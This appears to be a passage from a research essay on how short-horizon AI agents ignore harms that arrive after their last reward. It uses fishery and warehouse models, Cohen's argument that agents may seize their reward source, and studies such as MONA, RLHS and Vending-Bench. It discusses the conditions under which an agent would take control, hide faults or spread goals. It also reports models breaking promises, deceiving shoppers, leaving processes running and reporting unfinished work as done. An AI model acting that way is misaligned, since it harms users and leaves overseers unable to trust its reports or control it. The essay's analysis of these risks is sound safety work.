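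### Goals that spread between copies

A company could deploy a model that cares only about its current episode and later find copies with long-term goals. Many AI agents can now save notes that later copies read. A copy that wants future influence has a reason to write notes that give later copies the same aim, while a copy that cares only about its present reward has no such reason. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* gives this asymmetry as a reason to worry that long-term goals will spread. Such a goal may need to arise only once, perhaps by chance or because somebody gave one copy an unusually ambitious task.

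Whether the goal spreads depends on how many other copies each affected copy influences. Suppose twenty later copies read the notes each affected copy leaves. If one reader in ten adopts the goal, the number of affected copies doubles with each round. If one in forty adopts it, the number halves and the goal tends to die out. Developers can lower both the number of readers and the share that adopt the goal, for example by clearing the notes between tasks or checking what agents write in them.

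There is some evidence that agents pass things on in this way. In cybersecurity tests described in *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals*, separate agents worked together through shared files on GitHub, and the summaries they wrote when their working memory filled up carried mistaken assumptions through several handovers. Those were errors about the task, though, and a later copy may accept a factual claim more readily than a new goal. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes the spread of misalignment during deployment as the most plausible way for current models to become consistently hostile to their developers, but calls this quite unlikely because the models are too unreliable and too poor at secrecy and long-term planning.

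A copy that cares only about its current episode would have little reason to stop power-seeking from spreading to later copies. If it found a note urging them to seek power, it would gain nothing by deleting the note unless it expected a reward for doing so, because those copies would act after its episode had ended.

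## The argument that indifference makes an agent reckless

Some actions bring a gain before an agent's last step and a loss after it. An agent that ignores what happens after that step will take such an action if it can find one and nothing penalises it before the end, no matter how much the loss outweighs the gain. The unsealed valve in the warehouse basement was one example.

The agent's objective gives zero weight to what happens after the end, but the argument's other premises depend on the agent's situation and abilities. Actions that bring gains before the end and harm afterwards are common. A manager, for example, can skip maintenance, run up debts or use up a stock that other people will need. A more capable agent is better at finding such actions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes this point about agents that interfere with their own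 reward. People can see how tampering would increase reward, so there is no principled reason why an advanced learner designed to maximise reward could not see it too. An overseer has most control over the premise that no penalty arrives before the end, because a penalty that does arrive by then counts like any other reward.

People face the same temptation, but most give the aftermath some weight. A fisherman about to retire may still leave fish in the lake because his children fish, or because he owns the lake and can sell it for more with fish in it. An agent that maximizes only the sum of its own rewards has neither reason to hold back.

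### Running down a stock of fish

Suppose a lake holds 100 fish, and their number grows by 20 per cent between one step and the next. An agent manages the lake for five steps and receives a reward of 1 for each fish it catches. A fish caught at step one brings 1, but the same fish left in the water becomes 1.2 fish by step two, so the agent waits. At step five the lake holds

$$100 \times 1.2^4 \approx 207$$

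fish. The agent catches all of them and leaves none.

A manager who cared about later years could keep the stock at 100 by catching the 20 new fish at every step from step two. That brings only 80 fish by step five, but 220 by step twelve, and it can go on indefinitely. Until the last step, though, the agent would look more careful than the manager, because an inspector who visited at step four would find 173 fish in the lake and no record of any catch.

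A longer horizon only delays the collapse. With ten steps, the agent waits until step ten and catches 516 fish. But if there is a probability $q$ that the owner stops the agent before its next step, a fish left in the water is worth $1.2(1-q)$ to the agent. When $q$ is above one in six, this is less than 1, so the agent empties the lake at step one. An owner who responds to doubts about the agent by threatening to switch it off can therefore make the damage happen sooner.

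### The price of a fish left behind

The owner can change the agent's choice by crediting it at step five with an amount $v$ for each fish still in the lake. A caught fish brings 1, so the agent spares the fish only if $v$ is above 1. A successor that managed the lake for five more steps would let the stock grow until step ten, so it would value each fish left at step five at $1.2^5$, or about 2.49. If the first agent empties the lake, it gains 207 fish, but its successor loses the 516 it would have caught. Even 2.49 is too low for anyone who wants to fish after step ten, because the successor would also empty the lake.

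Optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time, has a standard treatment of this problem. The shadow price of a stock is the amount that one more unit would add to the planner's total. Woodward (2024), in *End points and transversality conditions*, shows that if a planner is free to leave any amount of the stock at the end, its shadow price there must be zero. Economists call a requirement of this kind a transversality condition. If the planner also receives a salvage value $S(x_T)$, another name for a terminal value, for leaving a stock of $x_T$ at time $T$, the condition becomes

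$$\lambda_T = S'(x_T)$$

where $\lambda_T$ is the shadow price at the end and $S'(x_T)$ is what one more unit would add to the salvage value.

With a fixed credit per fish left, the agent leaves either every fish or none. If the credit per fish falls as the stock rises, the agent leaves some and catches the rest. Suppose the agent receives $20\sqrt{R}$ for leaving $R$ fish. Leaving one more fish then adds about $10/\sqrt{R}$, which equals 1, the value of a caught fish, when $R$ is 100. The agent therefore leaves 100 fish and catches 107.

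Woodward's example of a salvage value is a car, which is usually still worth something when its owner is done with it. Someone who hires a car may instead have to return it with five gallons in the tank, so a rule, not a price, determines how much fuel is left at the end. Woodward also says that the real problem usually has an infinite horizon. A salvage value can stand in for the part that a shorter horizon cuts off.

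Models of fishing have long included a term for the value of what remains at the end. Booth's *Model for Optimal Salmon Management* adds a value $G(R_T)$ for the final year's salmon run to the industry's discounted profits. Lenhart and Workman (2007) devote a section of *Optimal Control Applied to Biological Models* to payoff terms at the final time. A plain sum of rewards has no such term, so its designer has valued everything the agent leaves behind at zero, perhaps without noticing.

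### Taking control of the reward

In the most extreme version of the argument, the agent takes control of the source of its reward and leaves people with nothing to live on. Michael Cohen, who also designed the boxed agent BoMAI, made this argument with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022).

In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera sees. Past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well: that the reward matches the number on the box, and that it matches the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a different number on paper in front of the camera. The reward matches the paper, so the agent rejects the hypothesis about the box. From then on, it tries to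 make sure the camera always sees a 1.

Even after sealing off the camera and holding up its piece of paper, the agent would keep using energy to protect the camera, because more energy can always make it slightly safer. It would do this even to cut the risk of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million. When an interviewer suggested in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* that sealing off the camera might be enough, Cohen replied, "But what if a comet comes?" People need some of the same energy to grow food, and although the agent is not trying to harm them, their survival adds nothing to its reward.

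The agent goes unpenalised here because it has already disabled anyone who could penalise it, whereas in the lake example the loss comes after its last reward. The conclusion depends on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in the interview along with some ways they could fail.

| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | A system for a narrow task may do well without such reasoning |
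| It plans rationally and recognises the value of testing its hypotheses | Cohen has designed an agent that does not do this |
| It does not start out almost certain that only the intended source matters | A chess program has a far simpler explanation of its rewards than one involving computers on Earth |
| Tests cost it little | An agent that counts only its next few rewards cannot spare the time |
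| Some course of action open to it would give it enough power | A sealed room may leave it no such action |
| It beats less capable opponents if winning is possible | Cohen considers this one clear |

The interviewer asked whether other advanced agents could keep such an agent in check. Cohen doubted it, because the agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. He did not expect the same behaviour from weaker agents, because an agent that could not win would be switched off for trying and would collect less reward over the long term.

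Cohen has since argued for legal limits. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, he asked whether policymakers could prevent anyone from ever deploying such agents. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) extend the concern to all agents that plan over long periods. They think tests are unlikely to reveal the danger in sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and propose that governments ban developers from building those.

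### Whether the paper test leads to a takeover

Turner's objection that training need not make a system want reward also applies here. His 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. For example, an agent trained to eat pizza would be a reward optimizer if it reliably chose the reward over the pizza when it could have only one. Turner later added a note that the essay concerns training methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment, whereas Cohen's argument is about agents that reason about where their reward comes from.

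Cohen answers in the interview that an agent facing one new video game after another cannot know in advance what each game requires. It must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with anything it observes. He also doubts that a system could collect far more reward than any person without trying to.

The interviewer raised evolution as a counterexample: it selected people for leaving descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and selects only on what actually happens, while a learning algorithm can also train a policy on hypothetical situations. Evolution has not yet had time to adapt people to sperm banks, but a learning algorithm could prepare a policy for something like them before they existed.

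This reply shows that a capable agent needs evidence about its goal, but not that the evidence is the goal. Suppose an agent valued a good world and used the number only to judge how good the world was. After holding up the paper, it would learn that the camera is easy to fool, and it would keep the view clear. The test leads to a takeover only if the agent's goal is the number it receives. AIXI has that goal by definition, but whether trained systems do is an open question. Designers can also directly weaken the incentive to tamper with the number, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* sets out design principles for removing it.

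### Why the length of the episode matters

The interviewer asked Cohen why the agent wouldn't just overwrite the memory that holds its reward, which seems much easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that people would notice and shut it down the next day, so it would also have to stop them. This answer holds only if the agent values tomorrow's rewards. If its episode ended tonight, it could overwrite the memory and would have no reason to stop people from shutting it down tomorrow.

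The effect of length can be worked out for the warehouse agent. Suppose it expects an average reward of $r$ per step for honest work over $m$ steps. Seizing control takes $k$ steps, during which it earns nothing. The attempt succeeds with probability $s$ and then brings 1 at every remaining step, while failure brings 0. The agent tries it when

$$s(m-k) > rm$$

If $r$ is 0.8, $s$ is 0.9 and $k$ is 5, the attempt has a higher expected reward than honest work only if the episode lasts more than 45 steps. In a ten-step episode, even an attempt that was certain to succeed would earn a reward of 5, compared with 8 for honest work.

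Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world for the next hour's reward. But he points out that if a clock determines when the hour ends, the agent might be able to break it. The designer should then ask how long it would take the agent to break the clock, not to conquer the world. This loophole exists only if the objective counts rewards until a signal arrives. If the objective counts exactly ten rewards, the agent gains nothing by breaking the clock.

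For trained systems, the relevant episode length is the one the system has learned to care about. Redwood Research suggests that developers give reward-seeking systems small tasks. A system told to advance the frontier of AI would gain more from controlling its developers than one told to improve a single training method with part of a budget. Splitting up the work would reduce efficiency somewhat, much as bureaucracy does in human organisations. Developers could also accidentally undo the benefit if they kept training a deployed system and scored each action by its estimated contribution to the success of the whole deployment. The system might then come to treat the deployment as one long episode.

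However, short episodes make the fishery problem worse. Two agents that each manage the lake for five steps catch 207 fish in total, because the second inherits an empty lake. One agent that manages it for ten steps catches 516. Shortening the horizon reduces the agent's motive to seize control of its reward, but also makes the agent disregard the lake's future sooner.

### What it costs to steer or satisfy the agent

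An agent that is indifferent to damage doesn't want the damage either, so a small reward can be enough to prevent it. Suppose two nets catch the same number of fish, but one destroys the spawning ground. A bonus of 0.01 for using the other net is enough to make the agent choose it. When the harmful action does bring a gain, the owner has to offer a reward slightly larger than that gain, whatever the size of the harm. At the lake, a little over 207 in credits protects a future catch of 516 fish, and the same amount would protect a catch of a million. But somebody has to foresee the harm and attach a reward to avoiding it before the episode ends, whereas an agent that cared about the lake would look for such harms itself.

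A similar reply applies to the takeover argument. Giving reward takes almost no resources, so people could let the agent have it. Redwood Research proposes giving such systems most of what they want as long as they appear to cooperate. In the warehouse, this means raising $r$. If $r$ is 0.95 and a takeover has a 90 per cent chance of success, seizing control does not increase the agent's expected reward, however long the episode is. Cohen's agent would still prefer to have the last 0.05, but it would not risk the rest for it at those odds.

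The proposal has its own drawbacks. An agent that receives nearly full reward whatever it does has little reason to ship crates, so the owner would have to reserve some of the reward for good work. Redwood Research also warns that satisfying a system's desire for reward could give any more ambitious aims it has greater influence over its behaviour.

Easily satisfied wants do not rule out a takeover, according to Redwood Research's 2026 account of what it calls outcome enforcement. A sufficiently capable system might find that taking control is the most reliable way to get even a modest outcome, because people are unpredictable and could change their minds. In the warehouse example, $r$ is the reward the agent expects, which can differ from what the owner promises. If the owner promises a reward of 1 at every step but the agent expects to receive it only 95 per cent of the time, $r$ is still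 0.95. Once the agent's chance of success reaches 99 per cent, seizing control has the higher expected reward in any episode of 124 steps or more.

The essay's author shares some of the doubt that such a modest goal would lead a system to take over the world, and has reservations about whether systems that capable would still seek reward at all. The doubt about takeover seems reasonable for a single short task, since the agent would have to give up reward it could earn at once. It is weaker for systems that care about their reward over years, because they would have to trust people to keep rewarding them even after those people had built much more powerful AI.

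### Misbehaviour that people notice early

Suppose an agent can cheat for a gain of 1, but there is a 10 per cent chance that people will find out after the episode and deprive it of 100 in later rewards. An agent that counts those rewards expects cheating to lose it 10 of them on average, so it behaves honestly. An agent that counts only the current episode ignores that loss and cheats. This makes it more reckless, but it also gives people more warning, because the far-sighted agent may wait to cheat until it is strong enough to win.

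Redwood Research expects developers to notice short-sighted reward-seekers before they become dangerous. Such a system has no later opportunity to wait for, so it may blatantly try to rescue a task that is going badly. It may also exploit its scoring in ways so inventive that it must have searched for them. Developers can look for this behavior by keeping some high-quality checks out of training and comparing the results.

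The owner of the lake could use the same method by first giving the agent a pond with ten fish in it. The agent would empty the pond at step five because it gains nothing from being trusted with the lake afterwards, whereas an agent that wanted the lake would not empty it.

A warning helps only if people respond to it well. Redwood Research describes developers in a race who find that their system is misaligned. They can use it anyway, train it until the signs of misalignment disappear, or fall behind their competitors. This training may produce a system that seeks reward more carefully, or one that cares about staying in use and so avoids anything that would get it withdrawn. The misbehaviour may also never look serious enough to make anyone stop. For example, if the owner retrains the agent each time it empties a pond, the agent may learn to leave fish in ponds but still empty the lake.

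## Delayed harms and unfinished commitments

The valve in the warehouse basement was corroding before the agent arrived, but an agent's own work can also cause problems that begin only after its last step. These problems take four forms.

| What the agent leaves behind | What in its objective permits it | Example in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| A late defect: a fault that shows only after the last check | Reward depends on the result of the check, which the fault does not affect | It fixes a rack with half the bolts. The rack passes inspection at step nine and collapses under a full load at step fourteen |
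| A shifted cost: working results that make somebody's later work harder | The sum counts the agent's own steps and leaves out everyone else's | It saves a step by not labelling crates, and the next shift spends a day opening them |
| A broken promise: something the agent agreed to do that falls due after the end | The payment arrives in time to count, and the performance does not | It takes a customer's payment for a delivery at step twelve and books no driver |
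| A running process: a machine, program or subagent that carries on without the agent | Nothing the process does after the last step changes the sum, and stopping it may take a step | It leaves a script that orders new pallets every night |

These can overlap. An agent that empties a lake before its last step, for instance, shifts a cost onto whoever fishes there next.

A collapsed rack is weak evidence about an agent's horizon, because a clumsy agent that cared about the warehouse could leave the same problems behind. But a capable agent with a short horizon should do well on whatever earns reward before the end and badly on the rest, while an incompetent agent should do badly on both.

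### Harm the agent never looked for and harm it hides

An agent that maximises the sum of its rewards seeks information only if the information could help it collect more reward. Testing the rack under a full load uses a step without shipping a crate, so the agent doesn't test it. If the owner asks at step nine whether the agent knows of any faults, the agent can truthfully say no, and the owner learns nothing about the rack.

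To conceal a fault, the agent must at least suspect it, and discovery must still be able to cost it reward. Suppose that at step six the agent notices the rack bending. With probability $p$, an inspector will visit at step eight, and if she sees the bend she will deduct $L$ crates from the agent's total. Hiding the bend behind some boxes costs $c$ crates and always works. Hiding it is better than doing nothing when

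$$pL > c$$

With $p = 0.5$, $L = 6$ and $c = 1$, the agent gives up one crate to avoid an expected loss of three. If the inspector comes at step twelve instead, she can't deduct anything the agent counts, so the agent leaves the bend visible.

The early inspection also gives the agent a reason to repair the rack. But if a repair would lose the agent two crates, hiding the bend would lose it fewer, so the agent hides it. It would repair the rack only if hiding the bend lost it more than two. An owner can check how often the early inspector misses something by sending another inspector after the agent has stopped, because the agent has no reason to prepare for that visit.

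Redwood Research suggests that an agent that covers up one problem may then have to hide the cover-up, with more to lose each time if somebody finds out. If developers trained a short-sighted reward-seeker to care about being caught later, its motive to hide things would last longer. A beyond-episode reward-seeker has that longer-lasting motive from the start.

### Why its promises fail

Suppose a customer offers the agent a bonus of 3 at step eight in return for a delivery at step twelve. The delivery is worth 4 to the customer and will cost somebody 1 when it falls due. The agent counts the bonus but ignores the delivery's value and cost, so it would accept just as readily if the delivery cost 100. It therefore promises the delivery but has no reason to arrange it, which would require booking a driver before step ten. The agent gains nothing by booking, and it loses a crate if booking takes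 a step.

A customer who foresees this expects to pay 3 for nothing and refuses. The agent gets 0 instead of 3, and the two sides lose a deal worth a total gain of 3. The agent's indifference to what happens after step ten has reduced its reward before step ten, so it would benefit from a way to make its promise believable.

Economists call this the last-period problem. Suppose the customer can trade at each of the ten steps, paying 3 first and then receiving work that costs the agent 1, and that a customer who loses money once never returns. At step ten there is no later trade to protect, so the agent would keep the payment and skip the work. The customer foresees this and doesn't pay at step ten. That leaves no later trade to protect at step nine, so the agent would skip the work then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so no trade takes place, although ten honest trades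 would have earned the agent 20.

This unravelling requires both sides to know which step is the last. Suppose instead that each trade is followed by another with probability $q$. An agent that always does the work expects $2/(1-q)$ from a new series of trades. Once it has the customer's money, doing the work is worth the cost when

$$q \cdot \frac{2}{1-q} > 1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

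The argument also assumes that the customer is certain the agent cares only about its own reward. A customer who thinks the agent might keep its word for other reasons may pay in the early rounds, and a purely self-interested agent can then gain by behaving honestly until near the end.

There are several ways to fix a single promise that falls due after the end, and one is a modified form of escrow. In ordinary escrow, a third party holds the customer's payment until the delivery arrives. This protects the customer but gives the agent no reason to accept, because a payment released at step twelve comes after its last reward. The third party has to hold the money for the delivery instead. At step eight the agent hands over 1, which is enough to hire the driver, and the third party then releases the customer's payment of 3 to the agent. The agent gains 2, and the customer gets a delivery worth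 4 for 3. The deal works because the agent does its part and gets paid before step ten.

The owner could also accept liability. He will still be there at step twelve, and if he must pay the customer 4 for a missed delivery, he would rather spend 1 on a driver, so the customer can now rely on the promise. But the agent's incentives are unchanged. It would still accept 3 for a delivery that costs 100 and leave the owner to pay the damages. To prevent this, the owner has to deduct the expected cost from the agent's reward when the agent makes the promise.

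A successor can also inherit the obligation. If another agent takes over at step eleven and loses more than 1 for breaking its predecessor's promise, it makes the delivery. This makes the promises reliable, but the first agent can then sell as many as customers will buy and leave the successor to keep them. The owner therefore still needs to limit what the first agent may promise.

Language models have broken promises in Vending-Bench, an Andon Labs simulation in which models run vending machines for a year. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a customer who bought an expired Snickers bar from Claude Opus 4.6. The model agreed to a refund and never paid it. According to Inc., the refund was $3.50, and in its reasoning the model weighed the risk of bad reviews against the time the refund would take. Opus 4.6 finished the year with about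 $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in a later run Claude Opus 5 averaged a record $11,182 while breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

The unpaid refund looks more like a repeated trade in which the customer has too little power to punish a cheat than a result of incompetence or a short horizon. The model had recognised the obligation and considered the possible consequences of breaking it. It expected that bad reviews could still hurt it during the simulated year, and it judged the risk worth taking. A test for the last-period problem would compare the promises that models break early in the year with those they break in its final days.

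### Ratings before and after the consequences

Companies often train chatbots on ratings that people give at the end of a conversation, before acting on the advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of collecting the ratings later.

Their main experiment used a simulated shop. The chatbot could see a full table of three products, with their prices and eight features. The shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. The shopper then bought one product or none. The researchers trained some copies of the same language models on ratings that shoppers gave straight after the conversation, and other copies on ratings that shoppers gave after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. A larger language model played the shoppers and simulated the outcomes.

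Liang and colleagues also measured how well each shopper did. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the shopper paid, with a maximum of 1. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero. In one example, the model trained this way falsely described two televisions as having 8K resolution, while the model trained with hindsight replied that none of the products had it.

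The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one or other version of Llama-3-8B:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the shopper did (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People gave both models similar satisfaction ratings before they knew the outcome, so a company that looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest model.

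The timing of the feedback explains the false claims here much better than incompetence does. Both versions started from the same model and could see the same product table, so the one that misled people had the information it needed to tell the truth. The last check rewarded its false claims, and the harm showed up only later. When the shopper gives the rating with hindsight, it depends partly on an outcome that the simulator can work out without reading the chatbot's claims, so raising the shopper's hopes no longer helps.

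The experiment shows what training favoured, but not whether the chatbot came to want high ratings. The consequences were also simple, since a single purchase either met the requirement or didn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need a more adaptive simulation.

### Code that the next agent inherits

Defects that surface late are fairly easy to study in software, because automated tests are the last check and the next change to the program can expose problems the tests missed.

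Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, drew 1,377 tasks from four collections of real programming problems. They removed the contents of certain functions from each program and asked an agent to rewrite them. They kept a rewritten version only if it passed every test of the original functions and had not already solved the next task. An agent then attempted that task twice, once starting from the agent's version and once from the human developers'.

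The four models tested usually did worse on agent-written code. The largest drop was for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, which has many multi-file changes. Its success rate there fell from 45.2 to 32.0 per cent. In four of the sixteen combinations of model and collection, the model did as well or better on agent code, though the clearest of those results rested on only 16 tasks. Small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors predicted the difference better than common measures of code complexity, which did not explain it.

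If an agent had a short horizon, we would expect its code to score perfectly at the last check and cause problems afterwards, as happened here. But an agent that wanted its code to last might have written the same code if it didn't know which unusual inputs would matter later. The comparison may also favour the developers, since the tests for the next task came from a project built on their code.

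Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, took 100 sequences of three successive changes from 50 Python projects. Five coding systems, each running on two models, attempted the second and third changes twice, once building on the developers' earlier changes and once on their own. The systems had no access to the tests used to score them. Across 1,996 pairs of attempts, they solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own work. When the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, their success rate fell from 33.6 to 19.6 per cent.

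Most of that loss came from work that was already broken. In 68 per cent of the pairs, the agent started from its own earlier code, which failed tests for an earlier task. In one project, an agent split its input into lines incorrectly, failed the first task, and then failed the second by reusing the same faulty logic. Agents ended with all tests passing in only 1.9 per cent of these cases.

| Condition of the code inherited from the agent | Success from the developers' code | Success from the agent's own code |
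|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests (1,349 pairs) | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes earlier tests (647 pairs) | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Where the inherited code passed the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared, and the small difference in the agents' favour could be due to chance. A capable agent with a short horizon should have produced a disadvantage in these cases, by writing code that passed each test but made the next task harder. Incompetence therefore explains these results better. The agents failed their current task, and the failure carried over to the next one. They also left old faults unrepaired, but this is weaker evidence of what they cared about, because nobody had asked them to make those repairs and they could not see the tests.

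The two studies' results differ for code that passes its tests, possibly because of the amount of code involved. Half of Pan and colleagues' projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, and the developers' changes were usually short, so there was less room for a hidden weakness than in the large codebases where Patel and colleagues found their biggest drop. The studies also used different models.

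Some evidence bears more directly on whether agents leave work for others. In *Needle in the Repo* (2026), a benchmark that checks the structure of code as well as its behaviour, 64 of 483 results (13.3 per cent) worked correctly but had the wrong structure. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that human developers did about 83 per cent of the later maintenance on files that AI agents had written. That figure does not measure whether the agents had created more maintenance work. The same study found that people changed AI-written files less often than human-written ones, which could mean that the code was sound, that few people used it, or that people found it hard to understand.

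### Programs that nobody stopped

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) points out that closing an agent's program may leave its requests running on other services, or leave other programs with tokens the agent passed on, which let them act on its behalf. It recommends cancelling the requests, revoking the tokens and keeping a final record. If a request can't be cancelled, the system should record a plan for undoing or limiting its effects.

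*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week study in which twenty researchers tested agents that had their own email accounts, lasting memory and control of a computer. One researcher asked an agent called Ash to watch a file for signs that it had gone out of date, and to write the time of each check into that same file. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition, announced that the setup was complete and moved on. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to stop later. But it left both programs running and offered to build a larger version.

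In another test, a researcher told Ash and a second agent to answer each other's messages. They did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The second agent also scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

Poor judgement about what people wanted seems to explain this behaviour better than ignorance or a short horizon. Ash's answer about the ten files rules out simple ignorance. It had also stopped a similar job by itself a little earlier, after about three minutes of watching files, because nothing was changing. A short horizon doesn't fit well because these agents ran around the clock and kept notes between conversations, so they had no obvious last step. The requests were also open-ended. Shapira and colleagues similarly argue that such agents can't reliably recognise when a task exceeds their competence.

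Sometimes an agent leaves a process running because its tool is faulty. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the same model in three coding tools and tried to stop a background task five times in each. Claude Code reported success and removed the task from its list every time, but the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped the process properly, and Gemini CLI had no command for stopping one. Because the model was the same, its objective can't explain the difference. Even an agent that cared about what it left behind would have believed Claude Code's report and left the process running.

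People who shut agents down can make a similar mistake. In a test described in *MemMux* (2026), ten agents had each started one helper program. Ending only the agents' main programs left all ten helpers running and holding a total of 303 megabytes of memory. Two tools that ended all of each agent's programs left no helpers running.

### Work that only looks good

Agents sometimes appear to know that their work is incomplete. Redwood Research's essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* draws mainly on one researcher's use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for large tasks whose results are hard to check. The models often skipped the harder parts, listed everything they had done and reported that the task was finished.

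For example, the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code so that it could be interrupted at various points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they ran only the old code. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When the researcher asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said no.

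Asking a second model to review the work helped only partly. Reviewers sometimes accepted a misleading description, even when instructed to look for the kind of cheating it hid. Runs that cheated could therefore score better in review while achieving less. The researcher suspects that training caused this behaviour by rewarding work that satisfied a grader who couldn't check it properly. The essay calls the result "apparent-success-seeking" and attributes it to a mixture of learned habits, not a deliberate plan of sabotage.

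In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Redwood Research calls such output Potemkin work, after the sham villages that supposedly impressed a Russian empress. It expects the problem to harm AI safety research more than research on making AI more capable. Developers can test a new training method by measuring its performance, whereas a weak argument about a future danger may look convincing until the danger arrives.

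The behaviour partly fits a short horizon, since the models did best on the parts that somebody would check. Their ready admissions are harder to interpret, because an agent hiding a fault to protect its reward might be expected to deny it, unless it thought that a direct question made lying too risky. The admissions show that the models could recognise the gap, but the essay leaves open whether they were aware of it when they wrote their reports.

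Other explanations involve no motive to look good. Redwood Research suggests that a model may lack good methods for work that is hard to check, because training gave it little useful feedback on such work. This is a kind of incompetence that checking too early or too narrowly can produce. The model may also put in little effort because training penalised long answers. Limits on memory probably contributed as well. Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it ran out of room for more text, and Opus 4.6, which had five times as much room, left tasks badly incomplete less often.

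The evidence comes from one person's experience with two models on unusually difficult work, so we can't infer a general rate from it. But a narrow check explains more of the skipped work than a lack of ability does. The researcher eventually got mostly complete work from the same models by dividing up the tasks, adding separate reviewers and sending unfinished parts back to a fresh copy. Some of the improvement came from the smaller tasks being easier, but the models could do much of what they had left out.

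## Ways to make a short-horizon agent mind the aftermath

To make the warehouse agent seal the valve in the basement, someone has to make one of its ten rewards depend on the flood. The flood comes after step ten, so that reward has to depend on either a forecast or a later measurement fed back into training. Either way, an agent rewarded according to the aftermath has a reason to influence it, and sealing the valve is only one way to do so. If the reward depends on a moisture meter in the basement, the agent can earn the same reward by wrapping the meter in plastic.

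### An overseer who supplies the foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose leaving the foresight to someone other than the agent. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent learns to choose each action only for the reward at that step, but part of the reward is approval from an overseer, who estimates how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. In state $s$, the agent takes the action $a$ with the highest value of

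$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval.

Suppose an engineer oversees the warehouse agent and expects a burst valve to do damage worth fifty crates. The agent gets 1 for shipping a crate and an approval of 50 for sealing the valve, so it seals the valve. Its horizon is now a single step, shorter than before, and it still gives no weight to the flood. It would get the 50 even if the engineer were wrong about the corrosion, and it would keep the 50 if the basement flooded anyway.

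Farquhar and colleagues use control incentives to compare MONA with ordinary training. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could collect more reward by controlling it. This requires a causal chain from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward the agent counts. They prove that an ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive over the current state and reward and all later ones, while a MONA agent has one over the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, but over nothing later. The proof is short because the MONA objective excludes later rewards. It assumes that the overseer settles the approval without observing what the action leads to. The agent can still gain by misleading the engineer about the valve now, but not by preparing to mislead her at step six.

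MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to earn high reward in a way its designers would not want. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model received a programming problem in plain language, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but was not instructed to check how much of the problem they covered. The code earned reward according to how many of the agent's own tests it passed. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, gives the example of a test that might supply an empty list and expect zero, which the code would pass by returning zero for every input.

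The researchers trained ten models each way, using identical rewards. The MONA models earned less of the measured reward but did better on thorough held-out tests. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan asked why a MONA model would avoid trivial tests, since these are just as correct as thorough ones. Lindner answered that nothing in the first step pushed the model towards trivial tests, and that the scoring model probably scored fuller tests slightly higher. If so, the result depends partly on the scoring model favouring thoroughness beyond what its instructions required.

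The second experiment used a small grid containing two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earned a reward of 1, each step subtracted 0.01, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. An agent could earn the reward twice by pushing a box in front of the camera. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, while fully myopic agents with accurate approval pushed in one box and stopped. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good results without hacking. A third experiment, on simulated loan applications, showed the same contrast between ordinary training and MONA.

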